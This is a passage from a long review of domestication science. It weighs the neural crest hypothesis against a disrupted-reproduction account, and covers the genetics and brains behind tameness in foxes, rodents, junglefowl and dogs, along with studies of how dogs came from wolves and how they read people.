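Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021) defended their idea within weeks in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*. According to Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Wilkins and colleagues complained that their critics had misrepresented them and pointed to the research their idea had inspired. Wilkins and colleagues also said the idea could be refuted if removing neural crest cells from embryos had none of the expected effects, if domestic embryos had no fewer of these cells than wild ones, or if domestic animals carried no mutations in neural crest genes.

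Only the comparison of cell numbers is a strong test of the hypothesis. Neural crest cells are known to form pigment and facial bone, so removing them would almost certainly change both. So many genes affect the neural crest that any two populations separated for thousands of years would probably have different mutations in some of them. Johnsson and colleagues noted in 2021 that the proposed embryo studies had not yet appeared, and suspected that they were harder to carry out than to propose.

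### Disrupted reproduction as a rival explanation

Gleeson and Wilson accept that domestic animals share a variable set of traits, and that many of these traits involve tissues from the neural crest. But they regard the second fact as a coincidence. Neural crest cells contribute to so much of the vertebrate body that almost any large change in selection will affect something they help to build. In their view, domestic animals resemble one another because domestication disrupts reproduction in similar ways:

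- Males no longer win mates mainly by fighting one another.
- Females have fewer males to choose from.
- Food becomes more reliable and predators less common.
- Captivity, or living close to people, puts mothers under stress, so those that cope better leave more young.

In the wild, horns, large canine teeth, bright colours and loud calls can help males fight or attract mates. Once people decide which males breed, these features lose much of their value and may shrink or fade over the generations. This would also explain why the syndrome differs between species and between the sexes. For instance, horns should shrink in species whose males fight with them.

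Gleeson and Wilson's main example is a colony of wild-caught Norway rats that the biologist Helen King bred for 25 generations in the early twentieth century. Only six of the 20 wild females bred at first, and nearly all of them failed to suckle their young, so King gave some litters to tame albino foster mothers. Over the generations, all the captive-born females became fertile and the rats lost their fear of people. Piebald, hooded and albino coats appeared, as did a form with a stubby tail. King had not tried to tame the rats or select them for tameness.

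The rats show that such changes can occur without people choosing tame animals. But they don't rule out the neural crest hypothesis. The first step of Wilkins and colleagues' chain requires selection for tameness, intended or not, and captivity favoured calm rats because frightened mothers failed to raise their litters. The aggressive line of foxes in Novosibirsk is harder to explain with the hypothesis. Gleeson and Wilson point out that these foxes also have traits of the syndrome, although researchers bred them for aggression. Selection for tameness can't explain that, but the tame and aggressive lines' shared fur-farm ancestry could.

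The disrupted reproduction hypothesis also has gaps. It doesn't obviously explain floppy ears, and Gleeson and Wilson accept that piebald coats may come from mild neural crest defects. They also concede that an explanation with several causes is harder to test than one with a single cause.

### Raccoons, dogs and lizards

Researchers can look for early signs of domestication in city raccoons, which nobody has bred. In *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025) started with 105,722 photographs from the website iNaturalist. They kept one per contributor, which left 19,495, and searched these for clear profiles of the whole head. Only 249 were usable, 211 from urban counties and 38 from rural ones. Because the photographs had no scale, the team divided the length of the snout by the distance from nose to ear.

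Snouts were 3.56% shorter in urban raccoons. The main analysis used 172 photographs from 2020 to 2024 and accounted for climate and latitude. The difference was just significant (p = 0.045, with the usual threshold at 0.05), but the model explained less than 5% of the variation in relative snout length. Raccoons in warmer places also had shorter snouts, and three climate zones made about as much difference as city life. Agreement between the people who measured the photographs was only moderate, at 68%.

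Apostolov and colleagues consider this support for the neural crest hypothesis. The result matches the hypothesis's prediction, but they didn't measure tameness or neural crest cells, and their analysis didn't include the animals' age or sex. If city photographs showed more young raccoons, whose faces are shorter, that alone could produce a small difference. Cities also change food and predators, so Gleeson and Wilson would predict similar changes, and the result isn't evidence for one account over the other.

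The larynx is a more specific test, because neural crest cells form its thyroid cartilage and vocal folds, and the original list of traits did not include it. In *The domestication of the wolf larynx*, Hansen, Grunstra and colleagues (2025) compared scans of seven wolves, 13 dogs with normal snouts and eight French bulldogs. The team included Fitch, who helped to devise the hypothesis. They marked 108 points on each larynx and ran a separate analysis without the bulldogs, because breeding for flat faces had badly deformed the bulldogs' airways.

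Normal-snouted dogs had larynges about 8% smaller than wolves' (p = 0.038), with a different shape (p = 0.002) and shorter vocal folds (p = 0.004). Relative to larynx size, the folds were only about 6% shorter, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.064). The comparison did not adjust for body size, although smaller animals normally have smaller larynges. Four of the seven wolf larynges had been cut out before scanning, whereas all the dogs were scanned alive, which may have affected the measured length of the folds.

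The difference in shape is better evidence, because it did not depend on the overall size of the larynx. It fits the neural crest hypothesis better than it fits Gleeson and Wilson's account, though a change in the value of male calls could also alter the larynx. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that inbreeding and genetic drift may have influenced their results, and that modern dogs are an imperfect guide to the first dogs.

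Wild lizards provide stronger evidence that the neural crest can link traits. In parts of Italy, common wall lizards have evolved brighter colours, larger heads and more aggressive behaviour, apparently because males with these traits win more contests. Horta-Lacueva, Uller and colleagues (2025), in *Neural crest cell biology shapes lizard skull evolution across evolutionary time scales*, describe this as the reverse of the domestication syndrome. They scanned the skulls of 62 males and recorded 77 points on each. Of these points, 40 were on bones that probably come from the neural crest and 35 were on bones from the mesoderm, another embryonic tissue.

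The neural crest bones differed significantly in shape between the original and the aggressive form (p = 0.002), while the mesoderm bones did not (p = 0.21). But the average differences in shape were similar (0.015 and 0.012), so the contrast is weaker than it looks from the p-values alone. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues then compared 174 species and major lineages from the same lizard family. Over that much longer period, the neural crest bones had evolved about 36% more slowly than the others. The researchers suggest that links between colour, behaviour and head shape speed up change when selection favours all three together, but slow it when selection favours a change in the skull alone.

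This result supports part of each account. Colour, aggression and neural crest bones changed together, as Wilkins and colleagues would expect, but the cause was competition between males, which is central to Gleeson and Wilson's explanation. Skulls of domestic animals have given less clear results. *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication* tested whether neural crest bones vary more than mesoderm bones in domestic mammals, and Gleeson and Wilson call the evidence from such work equivocal. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues cite another team's finding that the two groups of bones did not vary as separate units in domestic chickens.

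### An experiment that could separate the accounts

*The taming of the neural crest* distinguishes whether the traits occur together from whether the neural crest causes them. Most recent tests address only the first question because they measure adult anatomy. To answer the second, researchers need to examine embryos from animals whose breeding history they control.

Researchers could divide one wild stock of rats into several lines. In some lines, they would breed the calmest animals but let males compete for mates. In others, they would pair animals at random and keep the same number of young from each pair, which would remove most competition between males and most of the advantage that calm mothers have in captivity. After enough generations, they would count the migrating neural crest cells in embryos from every line.

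If Wilkins and colleagues are right, the calm lines should have fewer neural crest cells and more white patches, with the clearest effects in the calmest families. If their cell numbers were normal, the hypothesis would fail even if their coats and faces had changed. Gleeson and Wilson's account would gain support if male fighting traits shrank mainly in the randomly paired lines, whether or not those animals were tame.

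## Genes and brain changes behind tameness

Breeding for tameness must change something that affects how an animal reacts to people. Breeders see only the reaction. To find its causes, geneticists compare the DNA of tame and fearful animals, and neuroscientists compare their brains.

### How geneticists find genes for behaviour

Tame and aggressive lines of the same species differ at many points in their DNA, and most of these differences probably don't affect behaviour. One way to find those that do is to cross the lines. The first generation inherits one set of chromosomes from each line. When these animals reproduce, the two sets exchange segments, so each grandchild inherits a different mixture. Researchers test the grandchildren's behaviour and read their DNA at known points called markers. If grandchildren with the tame line's version of a marker tend to be tamer, a gene that affects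 tameness probably lies near that marker. The region around the marker can contain many genes, because chromosomes exchange only long segments in two generations. Breeding more generations shortens the segments, which narrows the search.

A genome-wide association study uses animals from an existing population, so it needs no special matings. Researchers check, marker by marker, whether animals with one variant behave differently from those with another. They need a very strict significance threshold, since testing 170,000 markers with no effect would produce about 8,500 false hits at p = 0.05. Family ties can also mislead them. If the boldest dogs in a sample come from one dark-coated family, genes for dark coats will seem to make dogs bold.

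Scans for past selection use only DNA. When a favoured variant spreads, the DNA around it spreads too, and the population loses variety in that stretch. Researchers therefore look for stretches where one line varies unusually little or two lines differ unusually much. Genetic drift can leave the same pattern, so a result is much more convincing when a scan and a breeding cross identify the same stretch.

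### SorCS1 in the Novosibirsk foxes

In 2018 Anna Kukekova's team published the fox genome and compared the DNA of 30 foxes, ten each from the tame, aggressive and unselected lines. After simulating how much genetic drift to expect, they identified 103 regions that selection had probably affected. Thirty of these overlapped with regions that earlier crosses had linked to behaviour, far more than expected by chance.

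The team then looked closely at one region containing part of the gene SorCS1. The gene's protein helps move receptors to synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to one another. About 61% of the tame line's chromosomes carried a version of this region that the team did not find in the aggressive line.

The Institute for Genomic Biology at Illinois describes the behaviour test, in which a handler stands near a fox's cage for a minute, holds the door open for another, reaches towards the fox for a third, then closes the door and waits for one more. The tamest foxes are still clamouring for attention in the last minute, and the gene SorCS1 seems to affect this persistence.

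Among the grandchildren of tame and aggressive foxes, those with two copies of the tame version scored 0.07 on average, and those with two copies of a version common in the aggressive line scored −0.55. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1, so the groups overlapped heavily. If the scores follow bell curves, a random fox from the first group would outscore one from the second only about two times in three. The whole region explained less than 3% of the variation in this behaviour, and Kukekova said that "tameness isn't associated with a single gene."

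SorCS1 is still a better candidate than most, because markers on either side of it had no significant effect on the score. Its activity in the brain alone would not make it a strong candidate, since more than 80% of the genes in the scan are active there. Obvious candidates can also be wrong. Tame foxes have less of the stress hormone ACTH, but Simpson reports that the gene for ACTH's precursor protein is equally active in both lines. The lower ACTH level must have another cause, perhaps a difference in how the pituitary gland releases the hormone.

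### Many genes with small effects

Most behavioural traits that geneticists have studied depend on many genes, each with a small effect. Selection changes these genes slowly, even when the animals' behaviour changes fast. For a variant with frequency p, the change in one generation is roughly

Δp ≈ i × a × p(1 − p)

Here i is how far the selected parents' average exceeds the population's, and a is the effect of one copy of the variant, both in standard deviations of the trait. The Novosibirsk team's strict selection gave an i of about 1.73. If half the chromosomes carry a variant with an effect of 0.05, its frequency rises by only about two percentage points in a generation. A variant with ten times that effect would gain about 20 points and soon be almost universal. But small shifts in the frequency of a hundred variants, all in the direction of tameness, can together make foxes much friendlier.

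Tameness depends on multiple genes, which helps explain why the share of elite foxes was still rising after 20 generations, when the effect of a single powerful gene would have levelled off. It also means that two equally tame foxes may carry different variants. If the tame foxes mate at random with respect to SorCS1, about 15% of them have no copy of the tame version, and other genes presumably make up for it.

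The Novosibirsk institute also bred tame and aggressive lines of rats. Chadaeva, Kozhemyakina and colleagues (2024), in *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes*, examined how active each gene was in four parts of the brain after about 90 generations. They listed 112 genes whose activity differed between the lines in at least one part, and seven that differed in all four. A statistical summary of the 112 genes' activity separated the tame rats from the aggressive ones, with 26 genes contributing most. That separation was nearly inevitable, because the team had chosen the genes for differing between the lines. Gene activity also responds to experience, so some of the differences may be effects of fear rather than causes of it.

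Researchers in Japan bred mice for a more specific trait, the motivation to approach a human hand. *Increased abundance of Limosilactobacillus reuteri in the gut of selectively bred high-tameness mice* (Biswa, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes two selected and two unselected groups, all descended from the same stock of eight wild-derived strains. This design separates the effects of selection from those of genetic drift better than a single tame line can. Earlier work on these mice had found two neighbouring regions on chromosome 11 that affect the behaviour, but the behaviour's heritability was low, so the team looked for other causes.

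Biswa and colleagues tested 80 mice from the 27th generation and found more of a gut bacterium, *Limosilactobacillus reuteri*, in the tame groups. When they added a strain of it to the drinking water of young unselected mice for three weeks, those mice approached the hand more and had more of the hormone oxytocin in their blood. They attribute the difference in bacteria to selection on the mice. That is less certain than the effect of adding the bacterium to the water, because the groups lived on separate racks and mouse mothers pass bacteria to their pups. If pups get this bacterium from their mothers, part of what looks like inherited tameness is not in the mice's own DNA.

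### Junglefowl and fear of people

The red junglefowl experiment connects tameness with the brain. In *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci Associated With Domestication‐Related Brain Composition*, Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025) bred birds from two captive populations into two lines, one selected for high fear of humans and the other for low fear. In the fear test, the lights come on in a dark arena where a bird is standing, and a person who has been standing still approaches in stages and finally tries to touch the bird. An observer scores the bird's fear from 1 to 5 every ten seconds.

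After eight generations, the team crossed four birds from each line and bred their descendants for two more generations. They tested 159 birds from the cross for fear of people, tested some of them for general anxiety too, and later weighed four parts of each brain. The DNA regions that affected fear of people overlapped with those that affected anxiety and brain proportions. Some of the regions that affected brain proportions also matched those found in a separate cross between junglefowl and domestic chickens.

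Guerrero‐Bosagna and colleagues conclude that selection for tameness could have driven the core of the domestication syndrome. Their result fits that idea, but they accept that either pleiotropy or linkage could explain the overlap. The cross was also small, with 159 birds, so they probably detected only the larger effects and overestimated them.

### Sociable dogs and the Williams-Beuren region

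The best-known candidate for a genetic cause of dogs' friendliness is a part of the genome linked to Williams-Beuren syndrome in humans. People with the syndrome are unusually sociable, even with strangers, but also have intellectual disability and anxiety. Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), in *WBSCR Locus*, review the evidence that this part of the genome affects both species. In 95% of patients, one copy of chromosome 7 lacks a stretch of 24 genes. An extra copy of this stretch instead leads to autism spectrum disorder, so fewer copies seem to increase sociability and more copies seem to reduce it.

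An early comparison of dogs and wolves found signs of selection near this stretch. A closer search found 89 structural variants, places where mobile pieces of DNA had inserted themselves. Four of them were associated with how strongly an animal attends to people. Two lie in GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, the genes thought most likely to cause the sociability seen in the human syndrome. The other two lie in the gene GALNT17, which the usual human deletion leaves intact, so the parallel between friendly dogs and the syndrome is only partial.

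POM121, another gene with variants in dogs, lies in a stretch of the genome that has become nearly uniform in the aggressive foxes rather than the tame ones. This region probably influences how mammals respond to company, but it does not simply turn friendliness on or off.

Shepelev and colleagues propose editing such genes to make farm animals less aggressive while keeping the fur or meat that people want. The human syndrome is a reason for caution because the deletion that makes people sociable also causes heart and blood-vessel disease. Since many genes each have a small effect, scientists would also have to edit a lot of them to match what breeders have achieved.

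### Working dogs, show dogs and fighting dogs

German Shepherds show how far behaviour can diverge within one breed. By 1909 breeders had begun to separate working dogs from show dogs. Marinescu, Svartberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Behavior in the German Shepherd Dog*, studied 373 dogs that had taken a standard Swedish test. In the test, a trained rater scores 33 reactions to strangers, toys, sudden noises and other events. The team could sort most of the dogs into two groups from DNA alone, and these groups matched the titles the dogs and their parents had won.

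The working dogs were bolder than the show dogs: more playful, more curious, keener to chase toys and friendlier to strangers. They did not score higher for aggression. Earlier estimates put the heritability of boldness at up to 0.25, enough for breeders to change it noticeably within a few generations. Breeders of show dogs mostly cared about looks, so some of the difference may have arisen because they stopped selecting for boldness. Without test scores from the original dogs, nobody can tell which group changed more.

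The largest genetic difference between the show and working dogs was in a region with genes for coat colour. One variant there had a frequency of 99% in show dogs and 36% in working dogs. A scan for past selection would have flagged this region first, although it may have nothing to do with boldness. The strongest associations with behaviour included one near TCF4, a gene that researchers have linked to neuroticism in people. These associations need confirmation in other dogs, because the team analysed some 40 related measures of behaviour and did not adjust the significance threshold for the number of measures.

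If two halves of one breed can differ this much, a dog's breed should be a poor guide to its behaviour. In 2022, Kathleen Morrill and colleagues used owners' answers about more than 18,000 dogs to estimate that breed explains about 9% of the variation in behaviour between individuals. Dogs of the same breed would then vary about 95% as much as dogs in general (the square root of 0.91). Owners' answers are imprecise, which probably lowers the estimate somewhat. Breeds can still differ on average, and a small average difference may matter more to a police force choosing among hundreds of puppies than to a family choosing one.

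Breeders of fighting dogs select for behaviour much more directly, and also train their dogs to fight. Even so, many of the dogs are not aggressive towards other dogs. One breeder told an undercover investigator, "You're lucky if you get one game dog in a litter." Cussen, Lu and Reid (2025) quote this remark in *Topography of violent intraspecific aggression in a subset of dogs from directionally selected lines*. They analysed videos of 137 dogs, seized from eight dogfighting operations, each meeting a life-sized plush Labrador. Specialists had already rated 92 of the dogs as severely aggressive to other dogs, and the other 45 had lower ratings of concern.

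Many of the severely aggressive dogs barely sniffed the model before attacking it quickly, with crushing bites to places such as the throat. The comparison dogs came from the same lines but behaved normally towards it. The technician who coded the videos did not know the ratings. Cussen and colleagues chose how many dogs of each kind to include, so the figures don't show what share of fight-bred dogs are dangerous.

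Such mixed litters would be likely if many genes each had a small effect. Each puppy gets a random half of each parent's variants, and in a randomly mating population about half of the additive genetic variation is among full siblings. Selection has therefore made aggression towards dogs more common in these lines without making it reliable. The aggression also stayed fairly specific to dogs, as none of the 137 dogs showed intense aggression towards people.

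### Brains of foxes and dogs

Many studies have found that domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. In a typical example, *Volumes of brain structures in captive wild-type and laboratory rats* found that laboratory rats had smaller brains for their body weight, and that some parts of the cortex had shrunk more than others. But dividing by body weight can be misleading. White Leghorn chickens have heavier brains than junglefowl, yet their brains are smaller relative to body weight because their bodies have grown even more. In a cross between the two, different regions of DNA affected brain size and body size, and the variants for larger brains came from the Leghorns.

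The neuroscientist Erin Hecht noticed that nobody in a television programme about the Novosibirsk foxes mentioned their brains, so she wrote to Trut. This led to *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression in the Russian farm-fox experiment*, by Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues, which compared brain scans of 30 male foxes from the tame, aggressive and unselected lines. Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021) reports that both the tame and the aggressive foxes had larger brains than the unselected foxes and more grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies. Many of the same regions were larger in both lines, including the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, which is involved in fear.

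The team tentatively suggests that fast selection on any behaviour may at first increase grey matter. Drift is another possibility, since there is only one line of each kind. The unselected foxes were also farm animals, so the scans don't show whether a century of farming had already shrunk or enlarged fox brains. Even so, the result contrasts with the reduction of about 2% that Wilkins and colleagues gave for the tame foxes, and it strengthens the case that small brains don't cause tameness.

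The amount of grey matter did not separate tame foxes from aggressive ones. However, the way volumes in the prefrontal cortex and cerebellum varied together differed between the three lines in order of tameness. Another such pattern, involving the hypothalamus, again grouped the tame and aggressive foxes together.

Dog brains also differ with what people bred the dogs to do. Hecht, Smaers and colleagues (2019), in *Significant Neuroanatomical Variation Among Domestic Dog Breeds*, found networks of brain regions whose anatomy varied with specialities such as scent hunting, guarding and companionship. Most of the change had occurred recently, within individual breeds. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Brain-Behavior Link*, the sample was 62 purebred pets from 33 breeds, about two dogs per breed. The specialities were also those of the breed, and a pet beagle may never have done its breed's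 traditional work. The scans are therefore better evidence that breeding has reshaped dogs' brains than that a particular brain shape produces a particular skill.

### Choosing by the reaction alone

Breeders selected foxes by how they reacted to a gloved hand and fighting dogs by how they fought, not by their brains or genes. Any internal change that produced the desired behaviour could be selected, so animals that behave alike in the test may differ in ways that matter in other situations.

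A junglefowl hen, for example, may stay calm as a person approaches because she has little fear of people in particular, or because she is less anxious about everything. The DNA regions linked to fear of people overlap with those linked to anxiety, which suggests that selection partly favoured lower general anxiety. Both kinds of hen would get the same low fear score, but the generally less anxious one might also stay put when a fox comes into the yard.

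## How wolves became dogs and how dogs read people

Dogs are the oldest domestic animal, and probably no other species responds so closely to people. They descend from grey wolves, which occasionally kill people and compete with them for game. If people have aligned any non-human mind, it is most likely the dog's. Whether they did so on purpose depends on how the first dogs arose, and judging how well it worked requires knowing what a dog understands and wants when it does as a person asks.

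### Ice Age dogs

The first dogs probably looked so much like wolves that nobody can reliably tell their bones apart. Until 2026, the oldest dog confirmed by genome-wide DNA came from north-west Russia and was about 10,900 years old. Two studies published that March found much older ones. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) identified a 15,800-year-old dog from Pınarbaşı in central Türkiye and a 14,300-year-old one from Gough's Cave in England. The Turkish dog was a puppy a few months old that probably looked like a small wolf, according to The Straits Times' *Oldest dog DNA suggests 16,000 years of human companionship*.

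DNA has also ruled out some older candidates. Based on skull shape and other features, researchers had identified animals from Belgium, Czechia and the Altai Mountains of Siberia, from about 28,500 to 34,000 years ago, as early dogs. The animals' genomes showed that they belonged to wolf populations that have since died out.

The other study, *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026), examined 216 sets of remains and identified 141 of them as dog or wolf. At Kesslerloch in Switzerland, 62 of the remains came from wolves and one from a dog that lived 14,200 years ago. That dog was already genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, so dogs must have begun to diverge from one another before then. Bergström and colleagues think it reasonable to place domestication several thousand years before that dog lived.

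Nobody knows where wolves were domesticated, or how many times. Early European dogs were more closely related to Ice Age wolves from Siberia than to the wolves around them, which suggests their ancestors came from the east. *Living Technology* cites estimates that the dog and wolf lineages separated between 20,000 and 40,000 years ago. But two populations of wolves can separate long before either lives with people, so these dates don't show when domestication began.

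The dogs mattered to the people they lived with. At Pınarbaşı, people buried puppies in the same area as their own dead, and the dogs ate fish that people had probably caught. At Gough's Cave, people cut and pierced the bones of dead dogs much as they did human bones. The dogs at these two sites were also more alike genetically than the people were, so human groups may have passed dogs to one another. This evidence doesn't show what the dogs did for people, but Laurent Frantz, who worked on the study, told reporters that they must have had some role because they would have taken a lot of resources to feed.

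### Scavengers or adopted pups

In one account of domestication, people played a passive part at first. Wolves that were less afraid of people fed on scraps near human camps, survived better and had more young, until a bolder population had formed. People later noticed that these animals barked at intruders or tracked game, and began to favour the useful ones.

Serpell (2021) argues in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* that Ice Age people could not have fed such a population of wolves. People lived at densities of roughly two to 12 per 100 square kilometres, and a wolf needs about 3 kilograms of protein-rich food a day to breed successfully. A pack of five living off a band of 25 people would need 15 kilograms of edible waste a day, or 600 grams from each person. Recent hunter-gatherers waste little and often take care to keep remains away from scavengers.

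He also objects that losing its fear of people does not make a wolf tame. In Algonquin Provincial Park in Canada, four wolves that had been taking food from campers attacked people on five occasions between 1987 and 2000. Ice Age parents would have had good reason to drive such animals away.

Serpell prefers the explanation that people took wolf pups from their dens and raised them as pets. Wolf pups form their main social bonds between about one and three weeks of age, so people would have had to take them very young or handle them often in the den. That is feasible, since recent hunter-gatherers have hand-raised wild canids and even breast-fed them. Most of the pets would have gone back to the wild as adults, as dingoes raised by Aboriginal Australians usually did. A few of the friendliest may have stayed and bred. People might have had little trouble feeding them in winter, because humans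 can get only about a fifth of their energy from protein and so would have had lean meat to spare.

His account depends heavily on evidence from recent hunter-gatherers, whose habits may differ from those of Ice Age people. It also has to explain why tame wolves stopped mating with wild ones, since a pet wolf that left camp to find a mate would not have passed its tameness on to the wolves in camp. Marsh and colleagues found that dogs have taken in very little wolf ancestry, despite living in the same regions as wolves for more than 15,000 years.

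The scavenger account has the same difficulty. Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025) explored it in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* by simulating about 500 animals over 15,000 years. They gave each animal a score from 0 to 1 for tolerance of humans. Tolerant animals were better at getting food from people, intolerant ones were better at getting wild food, and those that got neither starved. The population split into a tolerant and an intolerant group in 74.2% of runs when females preferred males with a similar score, but never split without that preference.

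Elzinga and colleagues conclude that 15,000 years could have been long enough for wolves to domesticate themselves. But people supplied an average of 15% of all the animals' food in these simulation runs, far more than Serpell considers plausible. When the team varied the settings widely and kept the mating preference, only 6.7% of runs produced a lasting split.

No one set out to make a dog in either account. Scavenging wolves would have changed without any human choice. People who raised pups chose which to keep, but they wanted a pet at the time and could not have foreseen its distant descendants. Serpell himself thinks domestication was probably unintentional. The origin of dogs is therefore as weak a precedent for deliberate alignment as the origin of cats or chickens.

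### Following a pointing hand

Researchers often use the object-choice test to study how well dogs understand people. A person hides food under one of two cups, out of the dog's sight, then points at the right cup, and the dog chooses. Guessing gives the right answer half the time. In some trials the person gives no cue, to check that the dog isn't finding the food by smell.

Brian Hare and colleagues made this test famous with *The Domestication of Social Cognition in Dogs* (2002). Dogs were better than chimpanzees at using human gestures to find food. Wolves raised by people did not show the same skill, but puppies only a few weeks old did, including some with little human contact. Hare's team concluded that domestication had favoured animals that could communicate with humans.

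The comparison with apes is less secure than it first seemed. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* describes apes' true ability as a matter of debate. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, for example, found that apes chose better when the containers stood farther apart.

In 2005, Hare and colleagues tested young foxes from the Novosibirsk experiment. The tame foxes followed human gestures toward cups as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from the unselected line. Nobody had bred either line for this skill, so the team proposed that it was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. A simpler possibility is that frightened foxes do badly because they watch the person instead of the cups. If so, selection removed an obstacle to using the gesture rather than improving the foxes' understanding of it. Genetic drift could also have contributed.

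Studies of wolf pups have produced conflicting results. Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared them with dog puppies in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021). The wolves had lived with human carers almost round the clock from about ten days old, while the dogs had stayed with their mothers and littermates. Even so, 17 of 31 dog puppies followed gestures reliably, and none of 26 wolf pups did. The two groups did equally well on memory and self-control tests without social cues, so the wolves weren't just generally worse at tests.

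*Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi et al., 2009) found a smaller gap. At eight weeks, wolves and dogs did equally well when the person pointed from close to the cup. At four months, dogs were better at following a brief point from farther away, but well-socialised adult wolves matched adult dogs. The wolves took longer to make eye contact with the person pointing and struggled more against the handler holding them, and the pups also bit her more. This behaviour could make them miss gestures they were otherwise able to use.

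### Puppies and heritability

Domestication could have selected directly for skill at reading people only if dogs differed in that skill for inherited reasons. Bray, Gnanadesikan and colleagues (2021), in *Early-emerging and highly heritable sensitivity to human communication in dogs*, looked for such differences in 375 eight-week-old puppies of known pedigree, bred as assistance dogs. The puppies followed gestures above chance from the first trial and did not improve with practice. Inherited differences explained more than 40% of the variation in how well the puppies followed a pointing hand, and a similar share of the variation in how long they looked at a person talking to them.

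A heritability of 0.4 is high for behaviour, but it concerns differences among these puppies and doesn't show that genes cause the difference between dogs and wolves.

It is also unclear what the puppies had inherited. Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs' heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, point out that the person's finger stayed near the right cup until the puppy chose, so the puppy could succeed just by going to the hand. Wolf pups and goats can also solve this version of the task. Heritability was below 20% in a very similar task, in which the person put a yellow block beside the right cup. If the puppies had inherited a special sensitivity to human communication, it should have affected both tasks. Cimarelli and Range suggest that some puppies may simply have had a longer attention span, which would have helped more in the pointing task because it always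 came later. In the gazing test, the puppies may have looked at the talking person because nothing else in the enclosure was interesting.

The University of Arizona said the puppies had had little one-on-one interaction with people. But Cimarelli and Range learned from Bray that people had handled them every day, and breeders had been asked to start stimulation exercises when the puppies were five days old. By eight weeks, the puppies had had many chances to learn that human hands bring food.

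### The ManyDogs replication

A dog might follow a pointing gesture either because it recognises that someone is trying to tell it something, or because hands and food often go together. Children follow a point only when the person first signals that it is meant for them, for instance by making eye contact. In *ManyDogs 1* (2021), a pilot study, dogs seemed to do the same. They followed a point after the experimenter looked at them and said their name, but not after she looked away and cleared her throat.

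The full study did not confirm this. *ManyDogs 1* (ManyDogs Project, Espinosa and colleagues, 2023) tested 455 dogs at 20 research sites and found that they followed the point slightly more often than chance in both conditions, with no significant difference between the conditions. In control trials, the dogs did not find the food by smell.

The gesture was harder than the one in Bray's study. The experimenter reached across her body with the arm farther from the cup and lowered it before the dog chose. Jeffrey Stevens, one of the project's researchers, thinks such choices of method probably explain the weak result (*Replicability in canine behavioral science*). Because the dogs barely followed the point at all, any effect of eye contact would have been hard to detect. The result is better evidence that dogs' skill depends on the exact gesture than that they don't understand what pointing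 means.

### Where the skill comes from

Hare's first explanation, that dogs were selected directly for their ability to read people, has the weakest support. Tame foxes acquired the skill without such selection, and adult wolves can do nearly as well as dogs. The explanation remains possible because differences in the skill between dogs are partly inherited.

His later explanation, that the skill is a by-product of tameness, fits more of the evidence. Salomons and colleagues also propose that selection for attraction to humans changed how dogs mature socially. An animal that likes people will spend more time near them and look at their faces more. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* reports that dogs consistently look at people more than wolves of the same age, even when people raised both the same way. In tests with an unsolvable problem, some of this difference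 may arise because wolves keep trying longer, while dogs turn to a person sooner.

Other researchers put more weight on learning. Free-ranging adult dogs were more likely to follow a pointing hand if it had just led them to food, according to *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity*. Learning alone doesn't easily explain why wolf pups with far more human company did worse than dog puppies. But inherited tameness can help dogs learn, since a puppy that stays near people has more chances to learn from them.

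Friederike Range and Zsófia Virányi argue that dogs inherited much of their cooperation from wolves, which hunt and raise pups together. In *Wolves Lead and Dogs Follow, but They Both Cooperate with Humans* (2019), Range and colleagues had wolves and dogs pull one end of a rope while a person pulled the other. The two species were about equally successful, but wolves more often took the lead and dogs more often waited for the person. If this is typical, domestication may have made dogs more willing to defer to people rather than better at working with them.

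### Gazing and oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in the bond between mothers and infants. Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed in *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds* (2015) that dogs had come to use the same system to bond with people. They measured oxytocin in the urine of 30 owners and their dogs before and after each pair spent half an hour together. Oxytocin rose in the pairs whose dogs gazed longest at their owners. Hand-raised wolves seldom looked their owners in the eye, and their gaze had no such effect.

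In a second experiment, the team sprayed oxytocin into the dogs' noses. Female dogs then gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin levels rose. The team described this as a loop in which gazing raises oxytocin and oxytocin encourages more gazing.

Male dogs showed no such response to the spray, though a general bonding mechanism should work in both sexes. The comparison with wolves is also weak because pet dogs and captive wolves lead different lives. Gwendolyn Wirobski and colleagues addressed this by including dogs that people had hand-raised and then kept in packs, like the wolves. They found the larger release of oxytocin in pet dogs but not in the pack-living dogs, and titled their 2021 paper *Life Experience Rather Than Domestication Accounts for Dogs' Increased Oxytocin Release During Social Contact with Humans*. The loop may well exist in some pets, but the evidence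 that it evolved during domestication is thin.

### What dogs want from people

In the object-choice test, a dog that follows a pointing hand gets food, so the test cannot show whether the dog cares about the person. Attachment tests come closer to showing this. They adapt a procedure psychologists use with infants, in which the caregiver and a stranger take turns leaving and entering an unfamiliar room. József Topál and colleagues tested 51 dogs this way in 1998. The dogs played and explored more when their owner was present, and greeted the owner more eagerly than the stranger.

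The order of events was fixed, so dogs might have played less later on just because they were tired. Emma Palmer and Deborah Custance reversed the order for some dogs in 2008 and still found that dogs played more with their owner. Márta Gácsi and colleagues found that dogs in rescue centres began to show attachment to a new person after only three ten-minute sessions together.

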